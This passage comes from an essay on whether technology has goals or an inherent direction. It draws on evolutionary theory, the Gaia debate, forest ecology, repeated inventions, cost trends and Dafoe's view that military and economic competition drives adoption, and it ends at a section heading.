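Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two habits that biologists easily confuse. One is treating an evolved organism as an agent, as when someone says that a swallow flies south because it wants to escape the cold. The other is treating natural selection itself as an agent, a "Mother Nature" who chooses the best designs. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha allows the first only where the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, normally its survival and reproduction.

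This condition matters because goals belong to wholes, not to the parts that have functions. As Okasha notes, we can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but it makes no sense to ask what the antlers' goal is. We can get from the functions of the parts to a goal of the whole only if those functions fit together, and sometimes they don't.

It usually works to treat an organism as a single agent, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress most conflicts of interest within them. Such conflicts are still fairly common, and they can't be explained by assuming that everything an organism does serves its own reproduction. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a version of the X chromosome that destroys all sperm with a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer working sperm than normal ones, which is bad for the fly, but the trait spread because it benefits the X chromosome.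 An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, but the ant gains nothing.

Treating selection itself as an agent is harder to justify. The smiths who copied the best plough each year ended up with the kind that had less room for improvement. A single agent who wanted good ploughs and could look ahead would have accepted worse ones for a few years. Okasha points out more generally that evolution can produce organisms with goals without having a goal itself. So proving that technologies evolve by selection would not show that their evolution is aimed at anything.

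Godfrey-Smith is more suspicious of this whole way of talking, and warns that it encourages "Darwinian Paranoia". According to the philosopher Walter Veit, Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had scored a propaganda success against a useful way of thinking without offering illuminating examples or an extended argument. Veit adds that Godfrey-Smith aimed his criticism only at the idea of selfish genes. Dennett's complaint is fair, but the warning applies well to technology. Once people believe that technology has an agenda, they can interpret anything as part of it. For example, they can explain a failed product as an experiment and a successful ban as a temporary retreat.

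### Rival firms, armies and plugs

The parts of technology mostly belong to people who compete with one another. Two phone makers each employ engineers, lawyers and advertisers to take customers from the other, and when one wins a patent case, the other may have to redesign its phones. Every component in those phones has a function, but one firm's components do not serve the same end as its rival's.

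Opposing armies design equipment to defeat each other's. An anti-tank missile is for destroying tanks, and a tank's armour is for stopping missiles. Weapons on both sides may well become more powerful, but anyone who treated the two armies as one agent with the goal of increasing military power in general would make bad predictions about what either will do next. Such an agent would presumably pass the best designs from each army to the other, much as a body sends oxygen to all its muscles, whereas real armies keep their designs secret and bomb each other's factories.

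People can create a common purpose where there was none by agreeing on a standard. While phones use two rival charging plugs, the makers of each lose when the other spreads. If they all agree on one plug, the firms that make phones, cables and chargers all gain when it spreads, and we can reasonably say that the industry wants more people to adopt it. The firms are united only on that question, and only while the large ones find the agreement worth keeping.

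A single firm or army comes closest to an organism. Wages, promotions, audits and courts martial do roughly what an organism's defences against internal conflict do, and about as imperfectly. A purchasing manager who takes bribes is a little like the infected ant, because the firm's money now benefits an outsider. But we can usually predict what a firm will do by asking what would be profitable. Technology as a whole has much weaker restraints on conflict, such as treaties and patent courts, and most of these leave its parts free to compete.

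### A population of one

Organisms evolved a unity of purpose because ancestors whose parts worked together left more descendants. Technology as a whole can't have acquired unity this way, because it has no competitors and leaves no offspring.

Biologists have argued for decades about a similar case. In 1974 the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed that living things keep the Earth's atmosphere in a state that suits life. They described this as "atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere", and Lovelock called the system Gaia. Most of the dispute was over the word "for". In 1981 the molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle reviewed Lovelock's first book on Gaia. In a passage quoted in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, he compared Gaia to a beehive, where bees keep the temperature steady because selection has shaped their behaviour.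 For Gaia to have evolved in the same way, he wrote, organisms that help to maintain it would have to leave more offspring than organisms that don't.

It is hard to see why organisms would spend energy on improving the air. If a microbe did, its neighbours would get the better air too, and could spend their own energy on reproducing. Richard Dawkins added in 1982 that selection couldn't work on Gaia itself either, an objection Stephen Jay Gould also made. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) summarises the reason, which is that there is only one Gaia and it has no "daughter planets".

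The Price equation shows the same thing. The only member of a population of one is always average in both fitness and the trait, so the selection term is zero. Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, draws this conclusion for Gaia, although he defends the Gaia hypothesis. Any change in Gaia as a whole belongs in the equation's other term, for alteration, and may come partly from selection among Gaia's parts. Selection among ploughs or phones may likewise contribute to any change in technology as a whole, but it favours whatever people copy, whether or not that is good for the rest of technology.

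### Selection by survival alone

Doolittle later became much more sympathetic to Gaia. From 2014 he argued that natural selection needs neither reproduction nor competition, because differences in survival can be enough. Consider a hypothetical group of 100 planets with life. On 50 of them, organisms recycle nutrients well, and life has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any given age. On the other 50, the chance is 60 per cent. After one age we would expect life to survive on 45 of the first kind and 30 of the second, so good recyclers would make up 60 per cent of the living planets instead of 50. After another age they would make up about 69 per cent, even though no planet had reproduced or taken anything from another.

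Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept that this can be genuine selection, but they disagree with Doolittle when he applies it to one planet. They borrow an example from Sober about a school class in which every child is good at music. If each child had intensive training, the training explains why that child plays well instead of badly. If the school admitted only children who passed a music exam, the exam explains why the class contains these children instead of others. Selection gives the second kind of explanation. An account of how one biosphere passed through a series of crises and became more stable gives the first kind, because it describes how a single thing changed.

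With only one biosphere, we also can't tell whether it survived because of some helpful feature or had the feature and survived by luck. Similarly, if a coin slightly biased towards heads is tossed once and lands heads, we can't tell whether the bias made the difference.

Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, think it doesn't matter whether anyone calls such a process Darwinian. They warn that "what survives has properties that let it survive" is almost a tautology, and that it begins to explain something only if the survivors also change along the way. Lenton describes how a single system might become more stable without any selection. For example, a gas molecule might wander at random through three connected boxes with room for 1, 10 and 100 positions. If it is equally likely to be in any position in the long run, it will spend about 90 per cent of its time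 in the largest box, although nothing pulls it there. Lenton thinks that biospheres similarly drift towards large, varied and stable states, because there are many more ways to be in such a state and they are harder to leave.

Doolittle's proposal would be useful for studying parts of technology that come in populations. Suppose 20 towns have trams with common parts that any workshop can repair, and 20 have trams that need parts from one manufacturer. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt and most of the second group close, survival alone explains why the remaining systems mostly use common parts. It doesn't explain why any town chose them. Doolittle, in *Darwinizing Gaia*, and others have looked for similar populations inside the biosphere. Boyle and colleagues (2025) simulated selection by persistence among versions of nutrient cycles. One kind of microbe can replace another in such a cycle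 while the cycle continues, as one company can take over a tram line from another.

The proposal is of little use for technology as a whole. A defender might look for a population in the past, because the peoples of the Americas and Eurasia developed their tools almost separately for more than ten thousand years. But two or three cases are too few to tell selection from luck, and most of the features now attributed to the technium appeared after the separation ended. Even if technology has become harder to destroy as it has grown, Lenton's molecule shows that this could have happened without technology trying to survive. Longer and longer gaps between major breakdowns would be evidence that it has become harder to destroy, but it may instead have become more fragile, as more of it has come to depend on the same power grids.

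### The forest as an organism

Ecologists once held a similar view of plants, and they were able to test it. In *Plant Succession* (1916), the American botanist Frederic Clements wrote that a plant formation, such as a forest or a prairie, is an organism that arises, grows, matures and dies. His reasons were close to Nagel's. After a fire, weeds come first, then shrubs, then trees, until the old forest has returned. In the same climate, a bare slope and a pond that fills with silt can become the same kind of forest. Clements called this mature state the "climax" and thought that a formation grows into it as a child grows into an adult.

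Henry Gleason, another American botanist, replied in 1926 that a forest is largely a coincidence. Wind and animals scatter seeds, and each species grows where it can tolerate the conditions. Similar places have similar plants because the same species can live there. On this view, a forest can grow back after a fire without having a goal.

If plant formations are organisms, the species in each one should tend to appear and disappear together as one climbs a mountain, whereas if Gleason was right, each species should become common and then rare at its own heights. In 1947 Robert Whittaker counted trees on the slopes of the Great Smoky Mountains and found mostly the pattern Gleason expected. Later studies of ancient pollen showed that trees that now grow side by side in eastern North America spread north after the last ice age at different speeds and by different routes, so their forest did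 not move as a unit.

Most ecologists stopped calling plant communities organisms, but they kept studying succession, which is real. They also didn't conclude that plants are independent of one another. Mistletoe, for example, can't live without a tree, which is compatible with Gleason's view.

A historian could apply the same test to technology. If technologies form one body, they should tend to arrive in a country together and in much the same order, whereas if each spreads according to its own costs and uses, the combinations should vary. Mobile phones became common in many African countries where few homes had ever had a landline, which fits Gleason's view better. Cars and petrol stations do arrive together because drivers need petrol, but that isn't evidence either way on whether cars form a larger body with unrelated technologies such as vaccines.

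### Haff's technosphere

Some recent writers have argued more carefully that technology as a whole has goals. The geologist and engineer Peter Haff describes a "technosphere", which includes most of the world's people along with their machines, farms, governments and armies. In *Technosphere* (2023), he treats it as a physical system like the atmosphere or the oceans, and says that it is largely beyond human control. Under his Rule of Agency, every system has an intrinsic purpose, "to ensure its own survival", which doesn't require consciousness. Under his other rules, the parts act to support the system's survival, and the system provides for them, or compels them, so that they do.

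Haff's theory is partly right. Someone who lives in a city depends on strangers for water, food and medicine, and has to do paid work to get them. Her work helps keep the whole arrangement going, whether or not she approves of it. But her employer and the water company each deal with her for their own reasons. Haff's theory requires a further purpose that belongs to the technosphere, and his rule supplies one only by giving a purpose to every system, including the oceans. If every system has a purpose, having one can't explain why the technosphere behaves differently from a river.

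To support the stronger claim, Haff would need a case in which the technosphere behaves contrary to what people want. If energy use falls in an epidemic and recovers afterwards, it probably recovers because people want to travel and heat their offices again. Stronger evidence would be a case in which most people, firms and governments wanted to use less energy and acted on it, but consumption still went back up because something in the system made up for each cut. We would then have to identify what was making up for the cuts, as with the thermostat.

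Haff also argues that when energy is plentiful, a system has more ways to increase its energy use than to keep it constant. That may be true, but there are also more ways to decrease it than to keep it constant, so counting the possibilities doesn't by itself predict growth. On control, he argues that the technosphere can behave in more ways than anyone trying to control it could know about or regulate. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could manage all of it, but a government can take lead out of petrol without doing so.

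Haff advises a compromise in which people support rising energy use and the technosphere "acquiesces" in directing more of the energy to medicine or to removing carbon from the air. The technosphere can't agree to anything, so people would have to direct the energy themselves. A critic of Haff at Gaian Systems holds that we have some small hope of steering the technosphere, and Haff's compromise depends on that hope.

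### Rainey's human–AI individuals

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey avoids the population-of-one problem by asking whether many new individuals might form, each made of people and AI. New kinds of individual have appeared before. The cells of plants and animals, for example, began as a partnership between two microbes, one of which became the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) argues that something a lineage has produced itself could also become part of a new individual. The combination would have to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits as a unit. He considers three ways this could happen.

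| Route | What it requires | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems that shape human life | People's success in having children depends on their ties to the system | The combination of people and AI doesn't reproduce |
| AI systems that reproduce | AI lineages with heritable differences, and a stable partnership with people | The interests of the two sides may conflict, and it is unclear what counts as reproduction |
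| AI systems that children inherit | A reliable rule that gives each child a system derived from the parents' own | Families pass on devices and data, but no such rule exists |

Rainey places today's large language models roughly on the first route, because developers retrain and update them and they do not reproduce on their own. He regards the third route as the clearest candidate for the kind of change he has in mind. His example is a society whose institutions give every child an AI system that carries over what the parents' systems learned.

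Even with such a rule, inheritance might be too weak to matter. If a company replaced every family's system with the same new model each year, and little of the parents' version survived, the differences between families would disappear before the children grew up, so selection could not act on them. The rule would also depend on the institutions that enforced it, so a legislature could end the process by changing the rule, at least while people still controlled the legislature. Rainey adds that kind of condition because, in the partnership that produced complex cells, the ancestor of the mitochondria lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. He warns that people could end up in the same position, and that having created AI would not protect them.

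He thinks businesses could come to reproduce too. They already vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system stored all of a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, someone could copy the system into a new company with new staff. The new company might resemble the old one as a child resembles a parent. To find out whether this was happening, a researcher would have to trace which firms had copied their systems from which, check that the new firms stayed more like their parents than like other firms, and see whether inherited differences affected how many new firms each one produced.

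## Do repeated inventions and steady trends show that technology has its own direction?

Technology might have a direction without having a goal, as a river does. People who have never met might keep inventing the same things in much the same order, and costs might keep falling at a steady rate whoever runs the factories. Kelly cites repeated inventions to argue that the conceptual essence of an invention is inevitable, and the essay *The future of AI is already written* argues similarly about AI. Such evidence is the best there is for an inherent direction, because it bears on what would have happened if particular people had acted differently.

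### Inventors with rivals

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone a few hours before a rival, Elisha Gray, reached the patent office. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected about 150 such cases in a 1922 article, "Are Inventions Inevitable?" Their list includes calculus, photography and the discovery of sunspots, which they credit to four people in the same year.

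Another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further in 1961. According to the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", meaning that several people make them independently. Discoveries that only one person seemed to have made were the "residual cases" that needed a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death. Other people made them again. This is about as close to an experiment as history usually comes, because Cavendish had kept the discoveries to himself and the others had to make them without his work.

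Most discoveries don't allow this test, because once a discovery is well known, nobody has a reason to make it again. A discovery with only one discoverer is therefore weak evidence against Merton. But he can't count it in his favour either, unless he has independent reason to think that others would have made the same discovery.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton was more cautious than he had been two years earlier. He pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He warned that if funders pay only one team to avoid duplication, a discovery could be far from inevitable for a time. If each team working on a problem has a 10 per cent chance of solving it in any given year, the chance that at least one of ten independent teams succeeds within a year is about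 65 per cent, and the average wait is about a year and a half. With one team, the average wait is ten years.

A list of coincidences also can't show how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count all the work in a field. Biologists who work out the shapes of proteins usually deposit their models in a shared databank before they publish, so the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could see when two teams had been working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins. Formal disputes over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02 per cent of successful American patent applications.

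At these rates, many ideas could be missed. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2 or 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will do so in twenty years. But important problems attract more people. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody publishes the idea in twenty years falls to 12 per cent.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) examined about 190 important inventions from a Wikipedia timeline, all made between 1800 and 1970. He found that 105 had more than one apparently independent inventor, counting serious attempts that failed and workable ideas that nobody built. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, more than one inventor succeeded or nearly did. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, makes the stronger claim that almost all significant new technologies were invented by two or more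 teams at nearly the same time. Potter's count doesn't support "almost all", but it does suggest that important inventions have rivals much more often than ordinary patents do.

### Why inventors converge

Bell and Gray nearly tied in inventing the telephone, which is good evidence that it would have arrived without Bell. But they lived in the same country, knew about the same telegraphs and could buy the same batteries, so their near tie doesn't show that the telephone would have arrived without the telegraph industry. The causes of such ties therefore matter, and there are at least four.

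Physics and earlier inventions limit what anyone can build. An aeroplane needs an engine that is powerful for its weight. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) dates such engines to about 1880 and the earliest feasible powered flight to the late 1880s, so the Wright brothers were not very late in 1903. Inventors build new things largely from existing components, and those with the same components often notice the same possibilities. Once steam engines existed, many people thought of putting them in vehicles.

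Potter later asked the AI model Claude to estimate when each of 166 inventions became possible. In the results, which (Roughly) Daily quotes, 150 appeared within 50 years of becoming straightforward to invent, and 30 appeared more than a century after they first became plausible. Potter stresses that these dates are an AI's best guess. He found that the wait between an invention becoming possible and appearing was much shorter after 1900, but this is partly because his list ends in 1970. Something that became possible in 1940 is on the list only if someone invented it within 30 years, and anything that nobody has invented yet is left out.

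An invention doesn't always appear as soon as its parts exist. The scientific and technical predecessors of the maser, a forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Inventors also need a reason to try. Many worked on safety lamps because ordinary lamps were setting off fires in mines, and seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel when rust was a costly problem. If miners had been able to work by daylight, hardly anyone would have spent years on a safety lamp, even though flames would have behaved the same way.

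A third possibility is that one inventor learned from another. Thomas Hancock in England and Charles Goodyear in America both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after he got a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Potter tried to leave out cases like this, but the influence of a journal article or a rumour is harder to rule out.

Research in different countries can diverge when war limits the exchange of ideas. The First World War delayed the delivery of enemy scientific journals by more than a year. In a study Clancy describes, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that the titles of papers from the two sides grew steadily less alike from 1914 until the end of the war. The two sides had started with much the same knowledge, but that alone did not keep their research similar. The war also gave each side different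 problems to solve, which may account for some of the divergence. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years. Nobody he asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

Finally, two inventions may count as the same only because they share a name. Potter's list includes the ballpoint pen that John Loud made in 1888, which worked badly and didn't sell. People usually credit the first useful one to László Bíró in 1938. Whether "the ballpoint pen" arrived on time therefore depends on which pen is counted, and the two are 50 years apart. In 1926 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor, and Potter counts it as an earlier version of the one that Bell Labs made in the 1940s. But Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials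 of 1926.

One reader who commented on Potter's essay felt that "the idea itself wants to be born". Only one of the four causes, physical limits and missing parts, gives this any support, because it applies to everybody, whatever they want. The other three depend on what people need, what they copy and what historians call things. Even with physical limits, we learn more from hearing that aeroplanes had to wait for light engines than that technology wanted to fly, because the first explanation identifies what would have brought aeroplanes sooner.

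### Two halves of the world

A harder test would compare people who shared almost nothing except physics and human nature. The peoples of the Americas and the Old World come close. By 1492, after more than ten thousand years of near isolation, both had farms, pottery, woven cloth, metalwork, cities and solar calendars. The Maya also wrote books. The first Americans arrived before anyone was farming, so they can't have brought farming with them.

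This is stronger evidence than Bell and Gray provide, and it supports the view that some inventions are likely wherever large numbers of people settle down. It doesn't separate the effects of physical limits from those of shared needs, because people everywhere have to eat and store food. Some of the similarities also depend on broad categories. Egyptians and Maya both built pyramids, but the Egyptian ones were tombs, while most of the Maya ones were platforms for temples. Both have that shape because a tall pile of stone stands up best if it is wide at the bottom. The Inca ran an empire with records on knotted cords, so they fit the common pattern if it requires record-keeping but not if it requires written texts.

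The best-known difference is in the use of the wheel. Potters in ancient Mexico made small clay animals that rolled on wheels, so people there knew of the wheel, but archaeologists have found no sign that they used it for transport. The usual explanation is that Mexico had no oxen or horses to pull carts. That explains the lack of ox-carts better than the lack of wheelbarrows, which a person can push and which the Chinese used from ancient times. Rough ground and the use of porters and canoes may explain why Mexico had no wheelbarrows either. We can't tell whether oxen alone would have led people there to develop carts, because the Spanish brought oxen and carts together.

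Matthijs Maas argues in *No True Scotland* that cases like this deserve more weight than they usually get. He has collected examples of premodern societies that took surprising technological paths. Some critics dismiss such examples as trivial or as dead ends, or attribute them to local materials. Maas mainly answers another objection, that these societies were not really technological. If we define a civilisation as a society that developed writing, roads and monumental buildings, then all civilisations converged on these by definition. Cahokia, a large and powerful society in North America, had no writing, and it would be arbitrary to exclude it for that reason.

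The economic historian Robert Heilbroner had a better reason to set premodern cases aside. He thought that capitalism acts on technology like a field of force, which makes technology's path easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. Maas replies that premodern societies were far from static, and that historians disagree about what started the Industrial Revolution. Which earlier choices matter depends on whether the cause was cheap coal, printing or population. This makes it hard to say which old technologies are relevant to modern ones, but it doesn't refute Heilbroner. Firms that compete in one market and read the same patents probably converge more than ancient kingdoms did. If so, markets and communication cause much of the convergence, and it should weaken where either breaks down.

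### Costs that keep falling

Steady trends are the other main evidence for a direction. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how reliable such trends are. Using the recorded costs of 53 technologies, they made forecasts from past dates by assuming that the average yearly change over the previous five years would continue. They compared 6,391 of these forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

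The simplest version of their model is:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the usual yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock. With logarithms, a fall from £100 to £90 counts the same as a fall from £10 to £9. The effect of a shock lasts, so if a shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's cost starts from the higher level.

Forecasts should therefore get worse the further ahead they reach. In the model, the expected squared error is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used. The first term comes from shocks that add up, and the second from misjudging the trend. With five past changes, the sum is 1.2 for one year ahead and 100 for twenty. The typical error grows with the square root of this sum, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as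 at one.

The actual forecast errors grew at close to the predicted rate. To match their size as well, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that shocks in neighbouring years were correlated. At horizons of more than eleven years, costs also tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast. But the method worked without any information about companies, inventors or governments. For solar panels, whose cost had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, it gave only about a 5 per cent chance that the price in 2030 would be as high as in 2013.

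Someone who believes in an inherent direction can fairly say that these trends don't depend on any one person, but the trends differed widely between technologies. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39 per cent a year and that of American milk by about 2 per cent. The price of coal went up and down over 150 years with no long-term trend, and nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. That was reasonable for studying how well one can forecast improving technologies, but it means their results are not evidence that technologies in general get cheaper.

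The trends also don't show what keeps costs falling. One explanation, known as Wright's law, is that costs fall because people learn from making more of something. Suppose that each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, and that production doubles every two years. The cost then falls by 20 per cent every two years, so a chart of cost against time shows a steady trend even though the cost depends on production. If buyers lose interest and the next doubling takes four years, Wright's law predicts that the next 20 per cent fall will also take four years, whereas a law that depended only on time would still predict two.

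For most technologies, past data do little to show whether costs fall with time or with total production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on each and found that they usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Sales may also have grown because costs were falling. A clearer test would be a sudden change in production unrelated to cost, such as a government order placed regardless of price. If the cost then fell faster than before, governments and buyers would have some control over the trend.

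### Moore's law was also a plan

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. Ten years later he changed this to every two years. The industry planned for this trend, though people often treat it as something that just happened. From the early 1990s until 2016, the industry published roadmaps that set out how small transistors should be by a given year, and what tools and materials factories would need to make them.

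A shared date is useful because a chip factory depends on many suppliers. A firm that makes machines for printing circuits has to start work years before anyone can use them. It would take a large risk if it didn't expect the makers of chemicals and silicon wafers to be ready at the same time. When all these firms plan for the year in a forecast, they help make the forecast come true.

It is uncertain how much difference this made. The roadmaps can't explain the doubling that took place before anyone wrote them, although managers already knew Moore's prediction and could aim for it. In the late 1990s, firms brought out new generations of chips sooner than the roadmap had scheduled, so they weren't simply carrying out a plan. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of hard disks fell even faster than that of transistors, though disks depend on different physics, so a fast and steady fall evidently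 doesn't require the chip industry's roadmap. The Soviet chip industry might have shown how quickly chips would improve without the roadmap if it hadn't copied so many American designs.

Setting a date couldn't overcome every technical problem either. Intel planned to start selling chips from its 10-nanometre process in about 2016, but didn't make them in large numbers until 2019.

Measuring the roadmap's effect would require delaying its dates by two years without changing any firm's budget or knowledge. If suppliers slowed down to match, the published dates were partly responsible for the original pace. If firms kept to their old pace, the roadmap mostly recorded what they would have done anyway.

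### Technologies that people dropped

Some modern technologies have stalled or disappeared even though they worked. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and for more than twenty years after it retired, no airline sold supersonic flights. It burned a great deal of fuel, and many countries didn't allow sonic booms over land. Demand was probably too low, as a defender of inherent direction may reply, but that means the direction of air travel depended on what passengers would pay and what governments would allow.

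Governments have also changed a technology on purpose. In 1987 they agreed to limit the production of CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators, and they later agreed to phase them out. Manufacturers switched to other chemicals, so people didn't have to give up their refrigerators.

Human cloning is a more complete case of restraint. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996, and others have since cloned many kinds of mammal, including monkeys, but there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. Many countries have banned human cloning, though the bans may not be the main reason for the restraint, because cloning often fails and few people want it. Comparing countries with and without bans would help show how much the bans matter. If clinics avoid human cloning even where it is legal, the bans matter less than they seem to.

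The claim that all such cases are temporary has content only if it includes a date, because one can say of anything that hasn't happened yet that it will happen eventually. Supersonic flights may well return, but even a delay of 30 years, which is short in the history of technology, lasts most of a working life.

### Lists made after the fact

Either side can produce a long list of examples. Ogburn and Thomas compiled theirs by searching histories of science for discoveries that people had made more than once. Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, describes in *Epistemic standards* how he collects inventions that seem to have come late, such as the bicycle and the cotton gin, as he comes across them. The lists prove that both repeated discoveries and late inventions happen, but they can't show which is more common, because Ogburn, Thomas and Crawford chose each entry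 for the feature that interested them.

Potter avoided part of this problem by starting from the Wikipedia timeline, which other people had compiled for another purpose. But the timeline includes only inventions with a profound and lasting effect, which inventors are especially likely to race to make. It also leaves out inventions that people could have made but never did.

The physical record is also selective. Maas cites the historian Benjamin Breen on wooden towers that the Kushan built near modern Peshawar in the second century. They were taller than almost anything in Rome, and they burned down completely. If societies differed more in what they made of wood, cord and cloth than in what they made of stone, they will look more alike to archaeologists than they were.

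To get a fairer sample, a historian would have to choose cases without looking at the outcome. She could pick 200 proposals at random from the engineering journals of 1900, including ones that nobody had built, and trace what happened to each. She would also need to decide beforehand how similar two devices must be to count as the same.

### What would have arrived anyway

Clancy concludes that the main trunk of scientific and technical knowledge is robust, but the positions of the branches and twigs are not. The evidence supports this if we are careful about what belongs to the trunk. In the 1870s, telegraphs were everywhere and several people were trying to send speech along a wire, so some device for doing this was very likely to appear even if Bell had given up.

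The timing is less certain. If an invention has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, it is likely to arrive within twenty years, but the average wait is ten. The form can also vary. Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons built different types of steam turbine in the early 1880s, so an engineer could have correctly predicted the steam turbine without knowing which kind of factory to build.

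Who ends up with a technology can depend on very little. Western Union owned the rights to Gray's telephone, and its legal dispute with Bell's company cost millions of dollars before it ended in Bell's favour in 1879. Most people could have made telephone calls whichever company won, but the result decided which one would own the business. In the 1930s, Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently invented the jet engine. If either man had failed, the world would still have had jets. But by the end of the decade their countries were at war, and it mattered to both air forces which would have jet fighters first, and how many.

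## Can competition produce results that nobody chose?

By the end of the 1930s, Britain and Germany each had a strong reason to develop jet fighters, because the other might get them first. Such a reason can spread a technology even among people who would prefer that nobody had it. If reasons like this are common enough in history, they could explain why technology seems to have aims, even if it has none.

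Farming may be an early example. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* (2025), the political scientist said that the average person's health and welfare probably got worse after people took up farming, and stayed worse until the Industrial Revolution. But an acre of crops feeds more people than an acre of forest, so farmers could outnumber their healthier neighbours and take their land, although nobody had set out to make people sicker.

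### Military and economic competition

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic or shapes society more than society shapes it. Its critics often say that a new technology merely opens a door. Dafoe, who studied these views before joining Google DeepMind, agrees but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He named this idea "military-economic adaptationism" in 2015. A society can ignore a new technology as long as its rivals ignore it too, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others have to copy that group or risk losing land, trade or people to it.

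Earlier determinists had written about technology almost as if it were a person. The historian Lewis Mumford called it "the Machine", and the French thinker Jacques Ellul called it "la technique". Later sociologists and historians, the constructivists, studied how people developed particular devices. They replied that they had found designers, officials and customers with rival plans, but no "Machine" acting on its own. Early bicycle makers, for example, could have settled on a different shape.

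Dafoe thinks each side noticed something real at a different scale. Scholars who study a few people closely tend to find choices, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns. He compares them to scientists studying waves, some of whom explain ripples by the wind and others by thrown stones, while one eccentric reports that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss this pattern because the eccentric can't explain it, but the eccentric still needs to find a mechanism. Dafoe offers competition as the mechanism for the patterns in history.

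In his account, societies and firms compete, along with their laws, habits and tools. For example, armies compete with each other, but the cannons and bows they use do not. *Institutional selection in international relations* (Spruyt, 1994) applied this kind of reasoning to forms of government. By about the middle of the seventeenth century, territorial states had displaced independent city-states and leagues of trading towns in Europe. One advantage of territorial states was their standardised weights and measures, and such economic reforms went along with a greater capacity to wage war.

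Dafoe describes several levels of selection. An inventor can build whatever she likes, but if she wants her invention to spread, she needs money and has to compete for it. A society may prosper and still lose a war, or win its wars and ruin its soil.

### Japan and the steamships

Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century. They restricted firearms and foreign contact for some two hundred years, while Western armies and navies pulled far ahead. Dafoe says the shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. This is an exaggeration, since farmers kept thousands of guns to protect their crops.

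In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded trade. When the Japanese asked whether he would return with his ships the following year, he said he would bring more. Fifteen years later the shogun had fallen, and the new government soon sent people abroad to learn how Western industry worked.

If no foreign fleet had come, Japan's rulers might have kept their old policy much longer, since it had already lasted two centuries. Geography had helped them. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a country on the Asian steppe could not have ignored its neighbours' weapons for nearly as long.

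Governments under foreign pressure could still refuse a technology, however, though they risked suffering for it later. The British had used steamships against China in the Opium War of 1839–42, yet in 1877 Chinese officials tore up the country's first railway, which they had bought from the foreign merchants who built it. China lost a war to Japan 18 years later, in 1895.

Dafoe's explanation works only if the new arrangement gives its users a real advantage, groups without it lose resources or copy it, and nobody can suspend the contest. We also need evidence of the advantage other than the victory itself. A gunner could have found such evidence by measuring the range of Perry's cannon.

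Wiblin asked whether modern Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, plans its cities out of fear of invasion. Dafoe granted that military competition has declined a lot, though he thinks politicians can still win support for reforms by warning that a rival is getting ahead. His example was Britain's local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited the country's tradition of local democracy. They lasted until they became too expensive and Britain built a national grid. Dafoe dated the change to the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament had already set up a board to build the grid, after the First World War strained the local systems. Cost seems to have mattered more than conquest here, since Britain's small power stations didn't lead any enemy to threaten invasion.

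### Two firms that would both rather wait

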